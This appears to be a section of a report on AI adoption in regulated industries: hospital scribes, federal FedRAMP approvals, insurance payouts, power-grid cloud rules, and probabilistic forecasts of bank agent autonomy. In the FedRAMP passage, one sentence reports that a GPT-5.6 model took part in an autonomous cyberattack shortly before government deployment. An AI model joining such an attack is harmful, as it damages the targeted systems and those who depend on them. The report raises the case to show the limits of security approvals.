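Hospitals were not mainly to blame for the low use of scribes. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes how one large academic health system made a scribe available to more than 2,400 clinicians at once on 15 January 2025. After TSB's failure in 2018, a bank would be very unlikely to deploy a core system this way. If a scribe fails, the worst result for most doctors is that they have to write their own notes again.

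Some health systems underestimated how many doctors would want AI scribes. Stanford Health Care expected 30% of its clinicians to use one by 2026, but 48% did (Bruce, 2026, *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned*). By an older estimate, doctors spent nearly two hours on paperwork for every hour with patients, so they had a reason to ask for help. HIT Consultant credited this demand with letting scribes skip much of the usual 18-month purchasing process.

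The benefits of AI scribes look real but modest. In the Mass General Brigham study, clinicians who used the scribe for most visits saved three times as much documentation time as users overall, but scribes did not significantly reduce work outside office hours. Extra visits brought in only $167 a month for each clinician using one. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) gives more favorable examples, including a 27% cut in time spent on notes at Intermountain Health in Utah. The association was about to host a webinar with Microsoft, which sells the scribe in that example.

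Checking a draft is less work for a doctor than for a bank's case handler, who has to read the file first. The doctor was in the room and remembers what the patient said, so she can quickly spot a wrong dose or an invented symptom, at least if she reads the draft the same day. Tired doctors will still sign some notes without reading them. An error in a signed note can mislead the next doctor and is much harder to correct than one in a draft.

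HIPAA did not have to change for scribes, because a scribe company that handles patients' records is a business associate, which the law already covers. Scribes generally do not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, the federal medical regulator, though an AI system that diagnoses disease may. Epic's marketplace also helped, because a company whose scribe already connects to Epic's software can sell it to hundreds of hospitals without building a new connection for each one. Three products account for more than 80% of the marketplace's installations, so hospitals are coming to depend on a few vendors.

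Regulation cannot explain the remaining differences between hospitals, because they all follow the same privacy law. After adjusting for size, location and other factors, the Emory researchers estimated adoption at 70% for non-profit hospitals and 29% for for-profit ones. Hospitals with better finances and heavier workloads also adopted more. The for-profit figure may depend on a few large chains, because a chain's decision counts once for every hospital it owns.

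Other AI tools in health care also mostly prepare work for a person. In the survey Fierce Healthcare reported, 43% of health systems used AI to improve clinical documentation, 36% to assign billing codes and 36% to draft replies to patients. Use of the reply tools had grown 80% in a year. These figures don't measure how often a nurse or doctor changes a draft reply before sending it.

### One approval for many agencies

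American federal agencies buy cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the White House's budget office set up in 2011. Under the traditional process, a provider documents its security controls against a common federal list, and an independent assessor tests them. One agency reviews the results and authorises the service. Other agencies can use the same file to grant their own authorisations without repeating the tests. Banks had no equivalent and mostly examined Amazon separately, although the EBA let them share the cost of audits.

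By the end of the 2021 fiscal year, 239 providers had authorisations, and agencies had reused them more than 2,700 times, according to a bill in the U.S. Congress to write the scheme into law. That is about 11 reuses per provider, each of which avoided another full review.

Reusing approvals did not help a provider get its first one, and only 239 providers were approved in ten years, about two a month. A provider had to find an agency willing to sponsor it, and that agency did most of the work, which other agencies could then use. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also found in 2019 that 15 of the 24 largest agencies did not always use the scheme.

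Those 24 agencies held 390 authorisations in June 2017 and 926 in July 2019, an increase of about 51% a year. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found a further rise of about 60% by April 2023, or about 13% a year. An authorisation for a survey tool counts as much as one for a whole data centre, so these figures measure how many services agencies use and are a poor guide to how much of their work has moved.

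The scheme then sped up. FedRAMP reached a record 114 authorisations by July of the 2025 fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total. The General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which runs the scheme, welcomed this as progress in streamlining it and reported that four services had won authorisation through "20x", a faster process then on trial. According to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025), 20x also removes the need for a sponsor. Its final rules came out in June 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*).

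In August 2025 GSA announced that it would give priority to AI assistants for routine use by federal workers, provided that they could meet the requirements within two months (GSA, 2025). ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on FedRAMP's list, and OpenAI planned to finish the lowest level of authorisation by early November. In December GSA expected its first three AI approvals in January. A six-week government shutdown in the autumn may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it had reached the moderate level. In November the AI search company Perplexity became the first to win a comparable certification under the full 20x process, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026).

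Eight months from announcement to moderate approval is quick for a government that approved two providers a month in the 2010s. However, FedRAMP checks how a service protects data and controls access, not whether a model's answers are right. In August 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies through the ChatGPT service that FedRAMP had already authorised. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that this came weeks after one of the models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack. A bank that let an agent settle disputes would have to test it again after such a change. An agency can reuse the old security approval, but that approval gives it no information about how the new model behaves.

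Agencies can also buy agents cheaply. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that GSA's discount agreements covered OpenAI, Anthropic and a Google package that included agents. OpenAI lists permitting, summaries, software development and draft letters to residents among the uses of its models. Most of these uses leave the decision to an official. There are no good public figures on how much agencies use the models or how often officials reject a draft.

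Governments have reason to keep officials in that position. From 2015 the Australian government used software to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The software spread their annual income evenly over the year, and when the result did not match what they had reported, the government demanded repayment with little checking by staff. The method was unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million. The software was far simpler than an AI agent, but it made unattended decisions about people's money. Refunds years later did not undo the harm to people who had borrowed to pay.

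### Insurers

Insurance is the closest of these industries to banking, and its cloud rules were similar. In the EU, the insurance supervisor's guidelines on cloud outsourcing applied from January 2021, about two and a half years after the banking ones, and DORA now covers both industries. In the United States, each state supervises its own insurers.

Old software constrains most insurers less than it constrains banks. A bank has to post payments every night, while a car insurance policy usually comes up for renewal once or twice a year. An insurer can sell new policies on a new system, move existing customers over as they renew, and close the old system when the last claims are finished. Life insurers have a harder time because a policy may run for 40 years. General insurers have therefore plausibly moved further into the cloud than banks, but the Capgemini and Cambridge surveys can't confirm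 this because both grouped insurers with banks.

Some insurers let software pay customers without human approval long before banks began testing agents. In December 2016, software at Lemonade, an American insurer that began as a technology company, checked a customer's policy, ran fraud tests and paid a claim for a stolen coat, all in three seconds. Lemonade has used the story for publicity ever since, and a coat is an easy case. Still, the payment was a level 4 action, and it was acceptable because a mistake would have cost the insurer a few hundred dollars and the customer nothing.

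Regulators and legislators worry much more about refusals than payouts. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified clinician to make any decision by a health insurer to deny care as medically unnecessary, so an insurer can't leave the denial to AI. The EU's AI Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, alongside credit scoring, but not car insurance. Since late 2023, about half of the American states have adopted a common bulletin that tells insurers to keep a written programme for managing AI and to take responsibility for what their vendors supply. An insurer can therefore automate payouts first and keep people deciding refusals, and a bank could do the same with card disputes.

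### The power grid

The electricity industry has moved the least to the cloud, at least for the systems that run the grid. Congress made reliability standards mandatory after the blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Operators in Ohio did not notice the problem developing, partly because their alarm software had failed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them.

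NERC's cybersecurity standards require a utility to identify each computer that could affect the grid, put it inside a physical and electronic boundary, and control who may cross that boundary. This works for a server in a locked room, but in the cloud the utility can't identify the device or list everyone who might have access to it. Folkerth (2026), a member of the team drafting new standards, concluded in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* that device-based standards cannot be applied to cloud services.

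Auditing rules make things worse, because NERC's auditors follow federal standards that require them to check the qualifications and independence of any other auditor whose work they use, and the scope of that work. A cloud provider that has passed FedRAMP therefore can't count on a grid auditor to accept the result, even if the data centre is the same. *BES Operations in the Cloud* (2023), a white paper by a NERC subcommittee, called for a way to accept outside certifications and treated this as central to cloud adoption.

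Tom Alrich, a consultant who follows the standards closely, wrote in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that larger utilities cannot run grid systems in the cloud without risking a finding that they broke many of the rules. A post on Energy Central, an industry site, said larger grid companies are "hardly using the cloud at all" for operations, even where they want to. Nobody seems to have counted how many use it this way.

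Smaller power companies provide a fairly good test of whether the rules are responsible for limiting cloud use. NERC grades systems by how much damage their loss could do, and the lowest grade carries much lighter duties. Folkerth reported that some small generating companies have put their control centres in the cloud, and that a few are now growing past 1,500 megawatts, the size at which stricter rules apply. The technology evidently works well enough for these companies, but growth alone may force them to leave the cloud or change how they use it. A similar test among banks, with Monzo and Starling, suggested that the rules were not responsible.

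The rules do have a physical reason. NERC's white paper sorted the parts of a control system by how fast they must respond and what would happen if they failed. The software that operators use to monitor the lines and to open and close breakers has to respond within about a second, and the subcommittee would keep it on the utility's own site. It thought outage management software could run in the cloud, and tools that estimate the state of the grid every few minutes might be split between the site and the cloud. If a grid operator had run its control software in the cloud region that failed for 14 hours in October 2025, its staff might have been unable to see or control the lines during that time.

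The rules also keep out tools that would make the grid safer. Utility Dive reported that ISO New England, which runs the grid in six states, told regulators it could not use some of its best security software on some of its most important systems because the software relies on the cloud. Folkerth said security products that run on a company's own machines are becoming less capable and more expensive than cloud versions.

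Rule changes have been slow:

- In December 2020 the federal commission told NERC to study whether companies could run grid operations securely in the cloud.
- In January 2024 revised standards allowed larger companies to store sensitive information about their systems with a cloud provider, as long as they control who can read it.
- In 2025 a drafting team spent eight months trying to fit the cloud into the existing standards and gave up in August.
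- In December 2025 the team proposed a parallel "100-series" of standards, which companies could choose for one system at a time.
- By August 2026 the team had posted draft language for four of these standards, with formal votes still to come, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026).

The series was still only a proposal in late November (Faulhefer, *BCSI in the Cloud*, 2026). The Department of Energy published 244 pages of cloud guidance on 1 December, but the guidance is voluntary and did not resolve the compliance questions (Ampyx Cyber, *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*, 2026). An earlier project, on running several virtual computers on one machine, suggests how long these projects usually take. Its project number dates from 2016, and its standards become mandatory in July 2028 (ReliabilityFirst, *RF Compliance Program Update Letter*, 2026).

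The 2024 change shows that a narrow fix can work. A cloud provider cannot use an encrypted file without the key, so the standards now focus on who can obtain and use the information, wherever it is stored. HIPAA treats encryption differently, requiring a contract even with a provider that has no key, but both rules were clear enough for companies to act on. A similar fix is harder for control software, because the cloud has to process the data and send commands, and encrypting stored files does not protect against a wrong command.

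Rules that limit the cloud also limit agents, because the leading models run mostly in data centres owned by cloud providers and AI developers. A large utility can use an agent for office work or planning studies much as any other company can, but connecting it to the control system would raise all the same questions as using the cloud there. Running an open-weight model on the utility's own machines would avoid the cloud problem but leave other problems unsolved. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warned that a vendor hosting a tool can update the model and change how the tool behaves without altering any of the settings that utilities must track.

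### What separates fast from slow

Three conditions explain much of the difference between these cases: whether others can reuse an approval, whether a person signs off on the output, and whether somebody can undo an error.

| Use | Reusable approval | Person signs off | Error can be undone | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribes | No official one, but a shared marketplace | Yes | Easily, before signing | Most Epic hospitals in about two years |
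| AI assistants in US agencies | Yes, for security | Usually | Usually, before a decision | Moderate-level approval within eight months |
| Automatic payment of small insurance claims | No | No | Mostly, and the insurer bears the loss | In use at some insurers since 2016 |
| Bank agents that settle disputes | No | No | Partly, if the customer complains | Rare |
| Cloud for large grid control systems | No | Too little time for many actions | Often not | Hardly any |

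With five cases and three conditions, many other explanations would fit just as well, and anyone can find conditions that match results they already know. But the cases do help rank the conditions. Scribes spread fast without a reusable official approval, while FedRAMP had one and was slow in its first decade, so reuse seems to be the weakest of the three. It mostly saves work for buyers after the first. Sign-off explains more, as long as it takes little effort. Insurers' small payouts show that a firm can leave people out of the process when it bears the cost of mistakes and that cost is small.

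Clearer rules had only a modest effect on banks' move to the cloud. The rules banks already faced were expensive to follow but possible, and Capital One managed to, though it was fined for a lapse. On the grid, a rule that companies could not satisfy stopped nearly all large ones, so NERC's new standards could matter much more than the banks' record would suggest.

Banks moved unimportant work to the cloud first, but that order is a poor guide to hospitals, which brought AI straight into the consultation, their most important work. How far the tool could go wrong before a doctor noticed mattered more than the importance of the work. An AI scribe takes notes and can't prescribe anything. By the same reasoning, a bank might sensibly use a drafting agent on its largest business loans before it lets an unattended agent refuse £60 refunds.

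## A forecast for agents, with its assumptions

Banks haven't used AI agents long enough for anyone to forecast adoption from that record alone, so a forecast has to estimate its speed from how older technologies spread. Researchers have found that forecasts based on such analogies are more accurate than an expert's unaided guess, but their errors are large, especially when the forecaster relies on a single case.

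### How well analogies predict

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a method in which experts list past situations, rate how similar each is to the current one and record how it ended. An administrator then derives the forecast, which makes it harder for the experts to steer it. When predicting decisions in eight conflicts, experts using only their judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while those using the method were right 46% of the time. Among those using the method who could name at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, accuracy was 60%. An adoption forecast is probably harder, because it has to include a date as well as an outcome.

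Researchers at the University of Bath ran a test closer to the present problem. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, took 23 consumer electronics products launched in the United States before 1995 and used them to forecast sales of 21 later ones, such as digital cameras and smartphones. They used the Bass model, a standard description of how a new product spreads:

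dY/dt = p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y)

Here Y is the number of people who have bought the product so far and m is the number who eventually will. The coefficient p measures how readily people buy unprompted, and q measures how strongly they imitate earlier buyers. If p is zero, the model becomes the S-curve used for the cloud, and q equals k.

The researchers took p and q from the old products and measured the average miss as a share of the new product's average annual sales. With one old product picked at random, the miss was 69%. With the most similar old product it was 65%, which was not a significant improvement. Averaging five similar products cut it to 53%, and adding more than five or six helped very little. Picking the best single analogy for each product with hindsight still left an error of 30%. In practice the errors would be larger, because the researchers assumed they already knew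 how big each market would become.

The cloud is therefore a weak base for a forecast if it is the only one, however similar it looks. The earlier sections supply seven speeds:

| Case | k per year | Years from 2% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' core workloads moving to the cloud | 0.13 | 30 |
| Australian businesses paying for cloud | 0.25 | 16 |
| Banks' applications moving to the cloud, as planned | 0.45 | 8.6 |
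| American hospitals adopting electronic records | 0.57 | 6.8 |
| All bank workloads moving to the cloud, 2021 to 2022 | 0.71 | 5.5 |
| Banks and insurers starting on the cloud | 0.95 | 4.1 |
| American health systems adopting AI note-taking | 1.08 | 3.6 |

Five of the seven analogies are about the cloud, so the seven are not fully independent. The two health care figures and those for Australian businesses and firms starting on the cloud measure breadth, which usually grows faster than depth. The spread is still useful because it gives a plausible range, from under four years to about thirty, before any adjustment for how agents differ.

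### Whether newer technologies spread faster

In the Bath study, forecasts of q based on product characteristics were too low by 0.26 on average. Newer products had spread faster than the old ones implied, and their shorter sales records did not explain the difference. If the same were true of agents, a k of 0.45 would become 0.71, and 8.6 years would become 5.5.

Studies of whole countries also find that new technologies arrive sooner than old ones did. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 47 years after their invention, with newer ones arriving sooner. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It put the average lag at 51 years for the telephone, 14 for personal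 computers and 6 for the internet.

This is hard to turn into a correction for agents. In rich countries, the lag was about 0.7% shorter for each year later a technology was invented. If cloud computing dates from 2006 and agents from 2023, the lag for agents should be 11% shorter than it was for the cloud. The estimate for technologies invented since 1990 is 7% a year, which would make the lag 70% shorter, but it rests on 12 observations.

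The lag also measures only when a technology arrives, so it is evidence about how widely a technology spreads, not how intensively it is used. Fink and colleagues reported no trend over two centuries in how intensively rich countries used technologies after adopting them. But they measured intensity relative to the average of those same countries, which hides any trend the countries share, so the paper is not evidence that firms take as long as ever to use a new technology deeply.

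### What the start of an S-curve hides

The alternative, fitting an S-curve to the data on agents themselves, fails because early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling, the level at which growth stops (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021, *Sigmoids behaving badly*).

For example, suppose agents do 2% of banks' work and k is 0.45. After a year, they will do 3.1% if the ceiling is 100% and 3.0% if it is 30%. No survey could detect this difference, but after 8.6 years agents would do 50% of the work with the higher ceiling and 23% with the lower one.

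Fitted curves also tend to err by placing the turning point close to the present, as forecasters of "peak oil" did for decades, and the ceiling at about twice the current level. A curve fitted to agents today might therefore level off near 4%. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes the same bias, in which the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) adds that the fit becomes reliable only once the technology has advanced a long way, when a forecast is much less useful.

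Sandberg and colleagues also point out that early adopters may behave differently from everyone else, so their speed may not predict how fast others will move. This concern applies strongly to banks, where most of the work agents do is programming, which is unusually easy to check.

### Starting depth and speed

The calculation uses a starting depth, a speed and a ceiling, initially 100%. The earlier estimate of depth was about 4%, two thirds of it programming. Agents do about 1.4% of a bank's work outside programming. The forecast starts at 2%, which is between these two figures.

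Going from 2% to 50% multiplies the odds by 49, whose natural logarithm is 3.89. Dividing 3.89 by 0.45 gives 8.6 years, so the share would reach 50% in the middle of 2035. At twice that speed, it would take 4.3 years, until early 2031. The table shows the years needed to reach 50% from other starting points.

| Speed | From 1% | From 2% | From 4% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.25 | 18.4 | 15.6 | 12.7 | 8.8 |
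| k = 0.45 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| k = 0.90 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The forecast depends more on the speed than on the starting depth. Doubling the starting depth from 2% to 4% shortens the wait by 1.6 years at the cloud speed, while doubling the speed shortens it by 4.3 years. Raising the starting depth from 1% to 10%, its whole plausible range, roughly halves the wait, while going from the slowest to the fastest speed in the table cuts it by nearly three quarters. Repeating the same survey a year later would therefore improve the forecast more than better surveys of how much work agents do today.

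The 0.45 came from banks' plans, which they mostly failed to meet. It is still a reasonable base because it measures depth and lies between the 0.13 for core systems, which agents do not have to replace, and the 0.71 for all workloads in a single unusual year.

### How better models change the pace

Cloud providers also improved their products every year, but a bank's 40-year-old ledger stayed where it was, because the provider's servers were never the obstacle. The technology's limits are a large part of what keeps banks from adopting agents, so progress in AI should affect adoption more than progress in cloud products did.

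An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps completes a 50-step task correctly 60% of the time. Assuming that developers halve the error rate every year, the agent would succeed 78% of the time after one year, 88% after two and 97% after four. It would reach 99% after 5.6 years, or after 1.7 years if errors fell tenfold every year. Halving the error rate each year is too slow to allow widespread unattended work before the 2030s, but a tenfold yearly drop would make it technically possible by the end of 2028.

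A bank doesn't benefit from a better model until it has tested the model, though. By the earlier arithmetic, ten reviewers would need 23 weeks to test 20 agents to the standard needed for decisions about customers' money. If a developer replaced its model every six months, the reviewers would have three weeks free between rounds. Such a bank would sensibly skip some releases, and its agents would lag behind the best models. This delay hardly affects drafting, where an employee notices within days whether the new model writes better letters.

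People who study AI disagree about how much improvements in the technology can speed up its adoption. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will transform society but argue that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that where safety is critical, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. They contrast their view with that of AI company chiefs who expect a century of progress within a few years.

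If organisations limit how fast agents are adopted, k stays near 0.45 however good the models become, and agents do 11% of banks' work by the end of 2030. If very capable AI removes the organisational obstacles too, k might be 1.5, and agents would do 89%. For the end of 2028, the two forecasts are 5% and 29%, a gap large enough for even rough surveys to detect.

The record of banks so far supports Kapoor and colleagues. Among the large American banks that KPMG polled, the share deploying agents did not grow in the first half of 2026, even though models kept improving. But organisations change faster when the reward is larger. Hospitals gave AI scribes to thousands of doctors within two years because doctors wanted them. Better agents can also do some of the organisational work, such as documenting an old process that nobody remembers. The forecast below therefore assumes that more capable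 agents will speed up adoption somewhat, but by much less than the fast view requires.

### Adjusting the cloud rate

Five differences between agents and the cloud change the speed of adoption, and they affect the four levels of autonomy differently. The sizes of the adjustments are judgements. The adjustment for better models is slightly smaller than 0.26, the amount by which the Bath researchers' forecasts missed the speed of newer products.

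| | Level 1: drafts | Level 2: acts after approval | Level 3: unattended internal work | Level 4: unattended, customers' money or credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rate | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Better models | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Cheap trials and existing contracts | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Missing guidance | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Harm from errors | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.10 |
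| Adjusted rate | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Existing contracts matter because many agents come in software that banks already rent. Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of companies' applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in August 2025. A bank may not use the agents in its software, but it can try them without finding a new supplier.

Cheap trials do not raise the forecast for level 4, because a trial of 50 cases reveals almost nothing about rare errors. The risk of harm slightly lowers the forecast for level 2, because a tired handler may approve a wrong refusal. It does not lower the forecast for level 3, where agents can also do harm, because most banks will let agents start with internal tasks that can be reversed.

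### Banks, level by level

The probabilities and dates in this and the next two subsections are this report's own estimates. They apply to the average across large banks in North America, Britain and the EU. For each of the four levels, the forecast event is that agents do a quarter of the work that level covers.

Each starting share is the share of British firms with agents at that level, multiplied by the earlier assumption that agents do 5% of the relevant work at those firms. For level 3, for example, 46% times 5% is 2.3%. To reach 25%, the odds have to grow by a factor of 14.2, whose natural logarithm is 2.65. If the log odds grow by 0.75 a year, that takes 3.5 years, so the share reaches 25% in mid-2030.

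The ranges assume a one in ten chance that the true speed is less than half the adjusted rate and a one in ten chance that it is more than double. The probabilities are based on the same assumption, then reduced by a twentieth for levels 1 and 3, a tenth for levels 2 and 4, and a fifth for the last row, to allow for a possible ceiling below the target. They are then rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Level | Event | Share now | Central date | 80% range | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
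|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents draft a quarter of case files, letters and reports | 4% | 2029 | 2028–2032 | 75% | 95% |
| 2 | Agents carry out a quarter of routine actions on customers' cases, with approval or without | 1% | 2031 | 2029–2036 | 35% | 80% |
| 3 | Agents do a quarter of internal processing unattended | 2% | 2030 | 2028–2034 | 55% | 90% |
| 4 | Agents make a quarter of routine decisions on customers' money or credit unattended | 0.25% | 2036 | 2031–2046 | 5% | 40% |
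| Any | Agents do half of all the bank's work | 2% | 2032 | 2029–2038 | 20% | 65% |

The last row uses a speed of 0.70, roughly the average of the four levels. The row counts a letter that an agent drafts and a person corrects as the agent's work, so it does not imply that banks will need half as many staff.

Firms will probably let agents do internal work unattended before they let them act on customers' cases with approval, even though unattended work ranks higher on the scale. More firms already use agents this way, and a bank that lets an agent sort files alone saves the whole cost of that work, while a bank whose agent sets up refunds for approval still has to pay staff to review them.

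Level 4 has by far the widest range, and its starting share is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten. The central date would be 2032 if agents now made 2.5% of these decisions and 2041 if they made 0.025%. Some banks will get there much sooner than the average. There is about an even chance that by the end of 2028 at least one large bank will let agents settle most of its card disputes without approval. Small refunds will come first and refusals of credit last, especially in the EU.

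### Other regulated industries

Only the estimate for AI scribes has a usable starting share, about 12% of American doctors' visits. If AI scribes spread as fast as electronic records did in hospitals, they would reach half of visits in about 3.5 years. The other estimates in the table are judgements based mainly on who signs off on the output and whether somebody can undo an error.

| Industry | Event | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
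|---|---|---|---|
| American health care | Scribes draft the notes for half of visits | 55% | 85% |
| Car and home insurance | Software pays a quarter of claims with no person approving | 50% | 85% |
| Car and home insurance | Software makes a quarter of refusals with no person approving | 5% | 20% |
| US federal agencies | Agents draft half of routine letters and case summaries | 40% | 80% |
| US federal agencies | A large benefits programme lets agents refuse claims unattended | 5% | 15% |
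| North American power grid | An agent sends commands to a large control system unattended | 1% | 10% |

Insurers will probably automate payouts about as fast as banks automate internal processing, because they have automated simple ones since 2016. The low figures for refusals reflect law and politics more than technology. Lawmakers could easily adapt California's rule on health insurers' denials to other kinds of insurance. Governments that remember Australia's unlawful debt claims against welfare recipients will be slow to let agents stop people's payments.

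Setting standards for the power grid takes years. If the cloud project, which began in 2023, takes as long as the one on virtual computers, its standards will become mandatory in 2035. Companies may be able to use the new standards earlier, but a utility would then need more time before trusting an agent to operate a breaker.

### How few vendors

Agents will probably keep banks dependent on the companies that already rent them servers. There is about a 75% chance that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will run at least two thirds of large banks' agent work at the end of 2030, counting both the agents and the models they use. In its banking forecast for 2026, Accenture expects banks to build agents on the big cloud providers' platforms, CIO Dive reported. The estimate is most likely to be wrong if banks run open-weight models on their own machines or if AI developers build enough data centres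 to sell directly to banks.

The chance that three developers will supply at least two thirds of the models, measured by use, is lower, at about 60%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had nearly two thirds of the mentions in the Cambridge survey, which did not measure use. The heaviest work may be more concentrated among a few developers, but cheap open-weight models are good enough for much drafting, and a bank can switch to one fairly easily.

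Banks may also abandon some of their early agent systems. Gartner predicts that by 2028, 70% of companies will abandon agent systems that a vendor's engineers built for them (*Gartner*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site Компьютерное Обозрение). Gartner's reasons are rising costs and the companies' inability to develop the systems after the contract ends. If banks do the same, many will rebuild on a standard platform, which would favour the largest sellers.

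The chance that the EU or Britain will designate at least one dedicated AI developer as a critical third party is about 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. European officials think such developers are likely to qualify, but Britain was slow to name its first suppliers, so designation by the end of 2028 is far from certain.

### Published forecasts

In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 81% of the 602 people who answered thought agentic AI would be "meaningfully achieved" by 2030. The share was 90% among financial firms, 91% among vendors and 65% among regulators. The most quoted version of this expectation wrongly gives 81% as the share of financial firms, and the Centre's own summary also attributes the figure to the industry.

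Nobody defined "meaningfully achieved". In the same survey, 30% of financial firms said agents had already achieved it, though only 23% had reached the scaling stage or beyond. A bank with a few useful agents could reasonably say yes, so the answers mostly reflect how many firms use agents, rather than how much each firm relies on them. Going from 30% to 90% in five years implies a k of 0.61, close to the rate at which hospitals adopted electronic records. The expectation is therefore ordinary, and it is compatible with a 5% chance that agents will make a quarter of decisions on customers' money by then.

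Bankers expect more of agents when asked about particular departments. According to CIO Dive, 57% of the banking executives Accenture surveyed expected agents to be fully embedded in risk, compliance, audit and fraud work within three years, and 56% expected broad adoption in credit assessment, loan processing and identity checks. The cloud forecasts bankers gave Accenture in 2021 proved far too optimistic, so their forecasts for agents are probably too high as well. Agents that assemble evidence for compliance officers could be common by 2029, but fully embedding agents by then would require banks to turn pilots into working systems far faster than they did in 2026.

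*Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027*, in The National CIO Review, reports that Gartner also expects agents to make at least 15% of daily work decisions on their own by 2028. At the rates above, agents would be doing about 10% of large banks' internal processing unattended at the end of 2028, and under 1% of the work on customers' cases. That would be about 5% of all the banks' work, a third of Gartner's figure. The two figures measure different things, because ours is a share of banks' work while Gartner's is a share of decisions in every industry, and an agent that sorts email makes thousands of tiny decisions a day.

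The "fail" in that headline refers to Gartner's (2025) more pessimistic forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. "Over 40%" does not mean "most". An analyst at Gartner's Japanese branch was still repeating the figure in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026).

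Banks can cancel projects and still adopt agents quickly if trials are cheap. A bank that starts 50 pilots and cancels 20 still has 30 agents. The forecast would be bad news only if banks cancelled the large projects and kept the trivial ones, and it has no information on which projects they would cancel.

Later surveys do not settle whether Gartner is right. Hale (2026), in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects over unclear goals. That is a share of firms, so a firm that dropped one project out of 30 counts the same as one that dropped them all. The figure also covers all kinds of AI projects, not only agents.

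Disappointment with the results is easier to establish. Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, reported that hardly any organisations had met their goals for productivity and savings from AI. In another survey, Gartner found that only 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. The 97% that missed their goals may still have gained something, since ambitious goals are easy to miss. But a finance director who has missed the target once will ask harder questions about the next project, which is one reason for not setting the speed at level 1 above 0.80.

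### What would change these estimates

The estimate for level 4, a 40% chance by the end of 2035, depends most on events that nobody can predict from a curve. The revised figures below are as rough as this estimate.

- **Formal American guidance on agents.** If supervisors accepted regular testing on samples of cases in place of approving each one, the chance would rise to about 55%. If they required a person to approve every decision on customers' money, it would fall to about 15%.
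- **A large loss.** Suppose an agent at a major bank caused losses above $100 million, or wronged hundreds of thousands of customers, before anyone noticed. The chance would fall to about 25%. Capital One finished its move to the cloud after its breach, but it had already committed itself, and most banks have committed themselves to very little at level 4. Such a loss is not far-fetched. Gartner expects companies to trace a quarter of their security breaches to misuse of AI agents by 2028, according to 钛媒体's *Gartner 2027十大技术趋势*, an article on a Chinese technology news site.
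- **Published results.** If a large bank published a full year's results showing that its agents settled disputes alone as well as its staff did, the chance would rise to about 55%, because other banks' risk committees would have something to point to.
- **Liability.** If a leading vendor agreed to pay for its agents' wrong decisions well beyond a year's fees, the chance would rise to about 50%. The vendor would have to believe in its own product to offer this.

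Ordinary surveys are more informative for the lower levels. If KPMG's polls at the end of 2027 still show about 40% of large American banks deploying agents, and the number of pilots has not fallen, the adjusted rates for levels 1 to 3 are too high. Returning to the cloud rate of 0.45 would move the central dates for those levels two to three years later.

The Bank of England and the FCA could provide the best check on speed by repeating their 2026 survey in 2028 with the same definitions. If the share of firms with broadly autonomous agents rose from 2% to 4%, k would be 0.36, and if it rose to 10%, k would be 0.85. But with about 105 firms answering in full, a rise from 2% to 4% would be only about two firms, so only a large jump would be convincing.

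## Whether regulated customers can make AI developers safer

Banks can probably make AI developers document, test and disclose more than they do now, because banks got cloud providers to do much the same. They have far less power over misalignment, the risk that a model acts against the intentions of its users or developers. Banks bring in only a small part of developers' revenue, and they don't see the strongest models until the developers choose to offer them.

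### What banks won from cloud providers

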